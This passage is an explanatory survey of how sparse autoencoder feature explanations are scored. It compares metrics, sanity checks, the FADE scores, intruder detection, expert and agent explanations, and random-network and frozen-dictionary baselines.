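One way to look for gaps is to have a language model write new texts from the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with ten texts per explanation, and for a significant share of the explanations, the texts failed to activate the feature. This test can miss explanations that are too narrow. Texts written to fit "'stop' after 'don't'" would all activate the "stop" feature, so the explanation would get a perfect score even though it leaves out "won't". When texts do fail, it is also unclear whether the problem lies in the explanation or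 the feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the explanation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early experiments, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

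The team applied this test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with an ordinary interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or lower. That is too many to explain by chance alone, even with only ten texts per feature. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would score 0.5 or below by chance. Across all the features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

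Poorly written texts could also have caused the low results, so human raters compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

The language model therefore performed its task correctly, but this does not prove that the features have gaps. The raters saw only a few examples of each feature. If a feature follows a narrower rule that neither the raters nor the language model identified, a text can seem to fit the feature and still break that rule. The feature would then be working consistently, and the obvious description of it would be too broad.

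Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as size increased among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including one meant to prevent problems of scale. To be included, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of its shortened examples. This excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones, so the averages describe only the more common and probably simpler features.

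Detection scores can instead rise with the number of features. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.70 with 16,000 features and 0.74 with 131,000. The two results come from different models, but they are compatible, because narrower features are easier to describe and a test with random negatives rarely includes the texts that those features miss.

### Testing the metrics with wrong labels

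The choice of metric determines how much these mistakes affect the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* measures this directly with two sanity checks, which change the labels for whether each text fits the explanation. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. With a good metric, the score should fall in both tests.

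The table shows the share of units on which each metric fell by more than 0.001, averaged over tests on vision and language models. To pass, a metric had to fall on more than 90% of units in both tests, and also on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

| Metric | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
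| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | unclear |
| Weighted mutual information | 96% | 59% | unclear |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Pearson, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% | no |
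| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Inverse AUROC | 53% | 100% | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| Spearman, top-and-random texts | 80% | 60% | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |

The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the two lists, so that the unit's activity predicts the label. Recall cannot fall in the Extra Labels Test because it is computed only on activating texts, and the wrong labels are all on other texts.

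Most of the other failures occur because units rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on a share $p$ of texts and the explanation starts out perfect. Doubling the number of positive labels creates a false-alarm rate of $p/(1-p)$, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. The fall is 0.125 for a unit that fires on 20% of texts, but a negligible 0.0005 for one that fires on 0.1%. F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 however rare the unit is, because half of the positive labels are now wrong. When units fired on more than 10% of texts, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels Test.

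Pearson correlation passes on ordinary texts but fails with the top-and-random sampling common in simulation scoring. This experiment used 25 texts from the strongest 0.2% of activations and 25 random texts. A random sample that small seldom includes any of the wrongly labelled texts, so the metric behaves much like recall. This may be why some of OpenAI's best-scoring neuron explanations turned out to be imprecise.

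These tests use a natural mix of texts, and adding hard negatives changes the result. If half of the non-activating texts in a test set fit an overly broad explanation, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75. A balanced score can therefore detect an overly broad explanation if the test includes such texts, but it does not measure how precise the explanation would be on ordinary text.

Tests with generated texts have the opposite bias. They usually treat ordinary texts as negatives, although some of those texts fit the explanation, so some positive labels are missing. PRISM, for example, compared a neuron's activity on texts written for a description with its activity on random texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combining the two.

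Another experiment used units whose correct explanation was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. It measured how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Pearson correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87) and AUPRC (0.84). AUROC scored 0.77, recall 0.67, and correlation computed on top-and-random texts 0.66. A drawback of cosine similarity is that adding the same amount to every activation can change it considerably, while correlation stays the same.

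### Ranking texts by activation strength

The yes-or-no scores don't account for how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang propose a score that does, without asking for exact numbers. The judge, a language model, reads the explanation and three texts, one each from groups with high, middle and low activations. Each text has its most strongly activating token highlighted. The judge ranks the texts by activation, and the score is the share of questions where it gets the whole order right.

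Three texts have six possible orders, so guessing is right one time in six, or 17%. A judge that always recognised the low text but had to guess between the other two would score 50%. Across more than 600 SAEs, features averaged a little over 60%, and the features that account for the most activation scored somewhat lower. Each feature gets only 20 questions, so its score can easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

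Zhang and Wang object to yes-or-no scoring because a random sample may contain no text that activates a rare feature, so a scorer that always answered "no" could make an explanation look perfect. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem in their detection scores by deliberately including 100 activating texts. The objection to predicting activation strengths on a fixed scale is stronger. If a feature's activations are mostly between 5 and 10 but its maximum is 100, a scale from 0 to 10 rounds nearly all of them to 0 or 1. Ranking avoids this because one extreme value does not change the order of the others.

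One test of the scores used 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and one that reversed the high and middle activations. For example, a feature might fire strongly on "terrified" and moderately on "worried", and the reversed explanation would give "worried" the higher activation. Both explanations imply that the feature fires on the same texts.

| Scoring method | Correct explanation scored higher |
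|---|---|
| Ranking three texts | 80 of 80 |
| Predicting binned strengths | 67 of 80 |
| Yes-or-no scoring | at most 22 of 80 |

Choosing by coin toss would pick the correct explanation about 40 times. Yes-or-no scoring probably did worse because it often gave both explanations the same score, and ties did not count as successes. The test isolates strength, the one difference that yes-or-no scoring leaves out, so it is good evidence that ranking can detect errors about strength, but not that ranking is better overall.

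The ranking score is also less likely than hard negatives to expose an explanation that is too broad. Zhang and Wang sort the texts on which a feature fires and reserve the strongest 20 for the explainer. The high and middle groups come from the upper half of the rest and the low group from the bottom, which may include some texts on which the feature does not fire. Most questions therefore compare activating texts with one another. For the "stop" feature, all three texts in a question might contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and "the word 'stop'" would then score as well as the correct explanation. A text such as "The bus stop was empty" would expose the mistake, but the test would rarely include one.

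## Telling a bad explanation from an uninterpretable feature

An explanation can score badly because the feature has no simple description, because the explainer missed the pattern, as in one explanation of the food feature from the last section, or because the scorer misapplied a good explanation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that current scores don't separate these causes, which leaves researchers unsure whether to rewrite the explanation or retrain the dictionary.

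If the correct description is known, a bad explanation must be the explainer's fault. *FIND* (Schwettmann and Rott Shaham, 2023) provides a set of functions that resemble parts of trained networks and come with correct descriptions. Language models described the overall behaviour of these functions but missed local details, so explainers can fail even when a simple description exists. Real features have no known correct description, so researchers can run several tests that fail in different ways, or measure interpretability without a written explanation.

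### FADE's four tests

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach and gives each explanation four scores: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. In September 2026, *SharedSAE* applied the same method to a dictionary shared by several language models.

Suppose a feature fires on mentions of lighthouses and also on the phrase "at the end of the day", but the explainer detects only the first pattern and writes "lighthouses".

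Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough for writing new texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts about lighthouses, and an AUROC compares their activations with those of ordinary sentences. FADE rescales it so that guessing gives 0:

$$\text{clarity} = \lvert 2 \cdot \mathrm{AUROC} - 1 \rvert$$

Suppose four of five written texts activate the feature, and the fifth, about a beam sweeping over the rocks, does not. The feature is inactive on nearly all ordinary sentences, so the first four texts beat almost all of them and the fifth ties. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.9 and the clarity is 0.8. For any rare feature, clarity is close to the share of written texts that activate it. (The published formula gives ties no credit. Taken literally, it would give a perfect clarity of 1 to an explanation whose texts never activated the feature, because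 of the absolute value.)

Responsiveness and purity use existing texts. FADE draws 50 texts from the feature's strongest activations and 450 from the lower ranges, and a language model rates whether each one fits the explanation clearly, partly or not at all. FADE then drops the partial matches. Here is a smaller version with 20 texts:

| Text | Activation | Fits "lighthouses"? |
|---|---|---|
| at the end of the day, it's about money | 9 | no |
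| the lighthouse keeper's logbook | 8 | yes |
| we lost, at the end of the day | 7 | no |
| at the end of the day nobody came | 6 | no |
| an old lighthouse near Brest | 5 | yes |
| 15 other texts | 0 | no |

Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity. The fitting text has the higher activation in 32 of the 36 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89 and responsiveness is 0.78. Purity is the average precision. For each fitting text, it takes the share of fitting texts among those ranked at or above it by activation, then averages these shares. The two lighthouse texts rank second and fifth, so purity is (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. Adding 400 more inactive texts would raise responsiveness to 0.99 and leave purity at 0.45.

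Faithfulness tests whether the feature can make the network write about lighthouses. FADE has the network continue 50 random texts while multiplying the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50, and a language model rates the continuations. If $R_0$ is the share about the described concept with the feature set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

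If 1 of the 50 continuations mentions lighthouses at a factor of zero and 15 do at the best factor, faithfulness is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.29. Puri and colleagues ran this compute-heavy test only if clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. An explanation that correctly describes a feature's effect on the output, but not what activates it, might therefore never be scored on faithfulness, the measure that suits it.

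### What a pattern of scores can reveal

Puri and colleagues illustrate four faults with real features:

| Explanation and feature | Low scores |
|---|---|
| "Belt", for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| A feature that reacts to "each" but also to many unrelated words | Clarity, purity |
| An explanation of only the main concept of a feature with several | Purity |
| A much too broad explanation | Responsiveness, purity |

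The first and last explanations are both too broad, but they don't score low on the same measures, probably because the texts they wrongly include aren't equally common. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions another kind of belt, the 450 texts from the lower ranges will usually contain one at most, so responsiveness and purity stay high. Clarity falls because the language model writes about seat belts and judo. An explanation that fits a tenth of all sentences would fail on the existing texts too. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) similarly notes that clarity penalises explanations that are too broad, while responsiveness and purity penalise those that are too narrow but tolerate slightly broad ones.

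Each pattern can still have more than one cause. Low purity for "lighthouses" could mean that the feature has two meanings. It could also mean that the feature is for navigation at sea and the other texts are about harbour pilots. A better explanation would fix the score in both cases. For a feature with two meanings, the explanation "lighthouses, and the phrase 'at the end of the day'" would have a purity of 1. Puri and colleagues accept this because FADE tests whether an explanation fits a feature, not whether the feature has a single meaning.

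Low clarity has a similar ambiguity. One SAE feature, explained as the token "self" in object-oriented programming, has a responsiveness of 0.93, a purity of 0.81 and low clarity. It does not fire on every "self". Either the explanation omits a condition, or the feature has arbitrary gaps like those caused by feature absorption. Reading the texts that failed to activate the feature would help distinguish the two. If a short exception covers them, the explainer missed it. Otherwise, the feature is more likely to be the problem.

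None of the four scores measures how accurately the model rates the texts. When Puri and colleagues compared raters with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as not fitting the explanation and 79% of those it had rated as clearly fitting. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 64% and 21%. Non-fitting texts outnumbered fitting ones by about 12 to 1, so if GPT-4o mini rated 2% of the non-fitting texts as fitting, they would make up about a quarter of all the texts it rated as fitting. The feature would be inactive on most of them, so it would seem unresponsive even if the explanation were good.

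Purity also varies with the choice of texts. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples, the purity scores of individual features did not repeat at all, so one low score is a poor basis for deciding whether the explanation is bad or the feature is uninterpretable.

### Better explanations for the same features

FADE is more informative when researchers change the explanations and keep the features. Puri and colleagues evaluated 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of two dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, once with the explanations on Neuronpedia and once with their own:

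| Features in dictionary | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Poor explanations therefore caused some of the low scores on Neuronpedia. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine their prompts. The larger dictionary scored lower with both sets of explanations. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. Such a feature could be perfectly consistent and still get a low score.

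Purity also depended on the explainer, averaging 0.35 with Llama 3.2 1B, 0.70 with GPT-4o mini and 0.73 with GPT-4o. The small gain from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o doesn't show that the remaining problems lie in the features, because all three models read the same kind of evidence, and some of it was useless. Puri and colleagues had split their texts into sentences, which removed the line breaks, so even a better explainer could not have found the pattern for a feature that fires on new lines. The explainer saw unrelated sentences and wrote "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

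In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate an MLP layer. They gave the explainer different evidence by tracing which earlier tokens contributed to each activation through attention. The texts that activated one feature in layer 12 had no clear pattern in common, but the contributing tokens were words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which refer back to something already mentioned. Some features that look uninterpretable in a list of activating texts can evidently be interpreted this way, and across features the method produced far fewer explanations with extremely low clarity than methods that use only activations.

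FADE also shows that a bad explanation can get a good simulation score. The research lab Transluce had published explanations for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by a model trained to do well on simulation. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. One of them, about names like "Bryson" and "Brianna", had a simulation score of 0.77 but a purity near zero, because the neuron also fires on the word "is" in some contexts and on certain patterns in code.

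### Scoring without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose argue in the conference version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* that the usual method makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. They therefore skip the explanation. Their main test, intruder detection, is the odd-one-out task described earlier. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. The intruder activates other features, and some of its tokens, chosen at random, are highlighted like the activating tokens in the other texts. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

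Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges. On 56 features of the small model SmolLM2 135M, they found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Bad explanations can't have caused the low scores, because the test doesn't use explanations. But the scores for individual features are noisy, because the judges saw only about 10 to 20 questions for each. If the true accuracy on a feature is 65%, a score based on 10 questions has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

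Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results followed the human ones closely but tended to be lower. In a smaller test, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. Someone who used it as the only judge would conclude that hardly any feature was interpretable, so a bad scorer is still a risk when there is no explainer.

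*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied intruder detection to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Of 141 features, 61 scored significantly above chance. The other 80 may have no pattern, or a pattern that the judge could not recognise.

The new assumption in these tests is that an interpretable feature's activating texts resemble one another in a way the judge can detect. The embedding version depends on this assumption most directly, because it uses only the similarity between texts. It would probably do badly on the "plus" feature from earlier, whose texts share no subject even though one word describes the feature. This may be one reason the embedding results agreed less well with the human ones. A language model given highlighted tokens can detect the repeated word. Neither test would do well on the feature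 for references to something already mentioned.

A feature with two clear meanings also loses points. Suppose the meanings are equally common and the judge picks the intruder only by similarity. Half the time, three of the four activating texts share one meaning and the fourth has the other, so the judge has to guess between the fourth text and the intruder. In the other cases, the intruder is the only text that doesn't share a meaning with another, so the judge picks it correctly. The expected accuracy is 75%, even though a short explanation could cover both meanings. A user study in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) avoids this problem for image models by asking people whether a neuron's strongest examples have one theme, two, three or more, or none.

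Similar texts can also make a bad feature look good. Kim and colleagues describe "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, each might fire on a random half of mathematical terms. Each feature's texts would all be about mathematics, so a random intruder would be easy to spot, but nobody could predict which feature would fire on a new mathematical term.

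In the DECODE system, a person first compares the texts of similar features, then checks explanations from three explainers, and three scores for each explanation, against the activating texts. If the explanations fail, the person decides whether the explainers missed a pattern in the wording, missed one in the context, or had no pattern to find. A classifier trained on these decisions labels the rest of the 16,384 features. No category covers scorer errors, but someone who has read the texts can overrule a bad score. Agreement among the explainers is weaker evidence than reading the texts, because they may all miss the same thing.

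### Experts who scored below the pipeline

If the low scores came mostly from the explainer, human experts with better tools should do better. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in a LessWrong post, *Automating interpretability with agents 2*. They first checked 50 explanations of Gemma 2 2B features from Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, and judged 19 inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next token, three were unclear or too long, and two were false.

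They then built an agent that could test its own texts, steer the model and revise its explanations. Interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine explanations and did the scoring. The results for the 27 features that had all three kinds of explanation were:

| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
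|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages of three scores. The experts' average is 68%, which is still too poor to be bad luck. If each method had an equal chance of being best on each feature, the experts would be best on at most one of the 27 features only about once in 4,000 tries. The small difference between the agent and Delphi could be chance.

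Parkhamchuk and Payne see the result as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many features may have no clean one-sentence description, whoever writes it. This could explain why the agent and Delphi score about the same, but not why the experts score 14 to 16 points lower. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation also beat both automated methods, though picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the explanations are no better. The best explanation averaged 92% for features concentrated on a single token and 77% for the most spread-out ones, which is better evidence for a ceiling. But each group has only five features, and explanations about one word may be easier for a scorer to apply.

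Another possibility is that the scorer handles short machine-written explanations better. One feature fires on "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, and random non-activating texts seldom contain the two extra phrases. The two explanations should therefore get similar scores if applied correctly, so most of the loss probably comes from Haiku misapplying the longer explanation. The embedding scores, which don't require a language model to apply the explanation, differ by less than two points. This is consistent with a scorer error, but embedding scores are too insensitive to detail to show that the experts were right.

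For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The scorer may not have made a mistake here, because detection tests what activates a feature and the expert had described what the feature predicts.

The experts' explanations may also have been weaker than they looked. The experts tried to cover edge cases, weak activations and effects on the output in one or two sentences. The agent could see its scores as it worked, and once tried 45 rewordings of an explanation for a gain of 2%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better by their own criteria, but they did not have other people predict activations from both sets. That test, or a rerun with a stronger scorer, would help distinguish scorer bias from bad explanations. Until then, the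 comparison is better evidence of a mismatch between the experts' explanations and the scoring than of a limit in the features.

Other work with agents gives some evidence against a fixed limit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised explanation beat the original for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would come first 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good.

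In a more direct comparison, *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that ran experiments and revised their explanations predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to fire on tokens that mark conceptual parallels. Features like this one had scored low because only one explanation was attempted.

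## Checking scores against random and untrained baselines

On a balanced test, guessing scores about 0.5, so a detection score of 0.74 looks like a success. But guessing is a weak comparison. A scorer might beat it without using the explanation, and a dictionary might beat it on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers check for this with null models, which are comparisons where they have deliberately made one part of the set-up random:

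| Null model | What is random | What a score well above the null model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | Which explanation goes with which feature | The scorer does well whatever the explanation says |
| Untrained dictionary | The dictionary's weights | Any direction in the network would do as well |
| Dictionary trained on a random network | The network's weights | The score reflects only the text and the network's architecture |
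| Partly frozen dictionary | The encoder or the decoder | Training the frozen part made no difference |

Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on fuzzing, detection and embedding, so their scorers got almost no help from clues other than the explanation, such as activating texts being odder than the rest. If a pipeline keeps the best of several explanations, the baseline needs to keep the best of the same number of random ones, as PRISM's results showed.

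The middle half of the random explanations scored between 0.45 and 0.57 on fuzzing. Random guessing on 200 independent texts would put the middle half between about 0.48 and 0.52, so some random explanations probably fit or misfit the texts by coincidence. A quarter of the random explanations scored above 0.57, so a score of 0.6 for a single explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

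The untrained dictionary had a median score of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with about 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained one. Most of the trained dictionary's lead over guessing therefore depends on training the dictionary, though this comparison doesn't show whether it also depends on training the network.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on five versions of each network:

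| Version | Weights | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The original ones | Yes |
| Initial | Pythia's weights before any training | Yes |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix | Yes |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for tokens | Yes |
| Noise control | The original ones, with a new random vector for every token in the text | No |

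Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 features active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features per dictionary.

For the largest model, the fuzzing results of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the dictionaries on ten times as much text made no real difference.

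A sample of 100 features can't reveal small gaps. If the scores of individual features have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so a true gap of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed. The result therefore shows only that the gap is small in large models, and it may not be zero.

The scores did reflect some faults in the dictionaries. When Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens, the scores fell sharply in the later layers. But dictionaries with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four features active at a time, scored about as well as the standard ones, though they reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

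Some of the features explain how a random network can score well:

| Network | Layer | Fires on | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 | "papers" | The word "papers", often for written documents |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | 24 | "tasks" | Nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs |
| Re-randomised | 20 | "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" | Nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something |
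| Trained | 8 | "Development" and "Authority", after "Economic" | Economic concepts, development and business |

In these examples, each feature from the random networks fires on a single token. Such features are easy to explain and easy to score by fuzzing, because the scorer only has to check whether the marked token is the right one. The explainer still got "Stark" wrong, although a one-word explanation would have been enough, so a better explainer might raise the random networks' scores further.

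### Counting the tokens that activate a feature

Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a feature is on particular tokens. They took the texts used to explain the feature and calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. If half of a feature's activation falls on "development", a quarter on "growth" and a quarter on "business", its entropy is 1.5.

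In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on many different tokens with no discernible pattern in the text.

High entropy is therefore a good sign only when the explanation also scores well. In the random networks, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower scores. This trend was weaker in the trained network, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. These features fire on many different tokens that one description covers. An average score doesn't show whether a dictionary has such features, since a feature for "tasks" raises the average just as much. Reporting the share of a dictionary's features that are high on both measures would be more informative.

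Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. The earlier feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0, even though the network has to use the previous word to compute the feature. A feature for "task", "Task" and "tasks" would have a higher entropy without needing any context.

### How token information survives random weights

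In a toy model, Heap and colleagues write an activation vector as $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the few concepts present, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the list $z$ is the same. If the word "tasks" always adds one direction before a random layer, it always adds another direction after the layer. A dictionary can learn the new direction as easily as the old one. The residual stream also helps, because each layer adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

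Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which may create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues generated vectors from 512 sparse concepts in 256 dimensions, along with matching noise vectors. Dictionaries could reconstruct the concept vectors with much sparser activations than they needed for the noise vectors. After both sets passed through a random two-layer network, the noise was almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as the concept vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve structure or create it.

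For explanation scores, preserving the text's structure probably matters more, because the scorer is given only text and can't predict a feature that reflects structure unrelated to it. The scorer's reliance on text also explains why the noise control is an easy baseline to beat. The control removes the link between tokens and vectors, which every other version keeps, and a dictionary that learned only that link would still score far above the control.

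### Three results that seem to disagree

The untrained dictionary's score of 0.55 is compatible with the high scores on random networks because the two experiments randomised different things. Paulo and colleagues put random directions into a trained network, and most of those directions respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries to find sparse structure in random networks, which still have some. We would expect both results if dictionary training can find token information in almost any network.

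*Towards Monosemanticity* also appears to conflict with Heap and colleagues' results, because its explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider the findings consistent, since they also found a clear gap in small models. They attribute the rising scores to larger models having larger dictionaries, whose features can be more specific and therefore easier to classify. A large enough dictionary could give many common words a feature of their own, even in a random network.

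The third result is from Karvonen and others, whose dictionaries captured much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, point out that sparsity in language matches meaning, because a word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific sense, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The kind of concept probably matters as well. A chess transcript lists moves, so whether a knight is on F3 at move 30 depends on all the moves before it. No single token contains the answer, and a random network has not learned to work it out. A test on language could likewise focus on features whose activations can't be predicted from the current token alone.

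### Dictionaries with random parts held fixed

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and limited what the dictionary could learn. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, with about 160 active on each token. They compared ordinary training with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's output vector keeps its random starting value, and training adjusts only the encoder.
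- In the soft-frozen decoder, each output vector may move, but its cosine similarity to its random start has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that detect the features keep their random values, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

To score the dictionaries, they sampled 200 features from each and had GPT-4o-mini write explanations from up to 15 of the strongest activating texts. GPT-4o-mini then classified 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per feature. For one popular design, BatchTopK, the soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines.)

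This was a single training run. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.01, so 200 features are barely enough to detect it. Both dictionaries also score close to the maximum of 1, which leaves little room for a difference to show on a test with easy negatives. Negatives chosen to resemble the activating texts might have produced a larger gap.

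The headline comparison also covers other tests and takes the best baseline for each. These are the results for BatchTopK on two of them:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, separates texts with that concept from texts without it. The soft-frozen decoder comes close to full training on reconstruction, and the frozen decoder comes close on probing, but neither comes close on both. In a causal editing test, the soft-frozen decoder matches full training.

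### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves an output vector a lot of freedom. If $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, training can reach

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

If $u$ is the network's direction for some concept, then $v$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. That is a very strong resemblance, because two random directions in this network's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

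Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction falling within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 1 in $10^{315}$. A soft-frozen vector therefore can't line up closely with a concept chosen in advance, but it may still have learned something about the concept, because it can turn a long way towards it.

They chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary training also moves the output vectors only a little at first. After 10% of training, a dictionary already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its output vectors were still close to their starting positions. This supports their suggestion that much of the early improvement comes from small adjustments to random vectors. It also means the soft-frozen baseline may not differ much from ordinary training.

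Stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 lowered the variance explained to 0.73 and 0.69, but probing accuracy hardly changed, at 0.64 for both. Korznikov and colleagues did not report explanation scores for these limits, so the ablation does not show whether the score would stay near 0.88.

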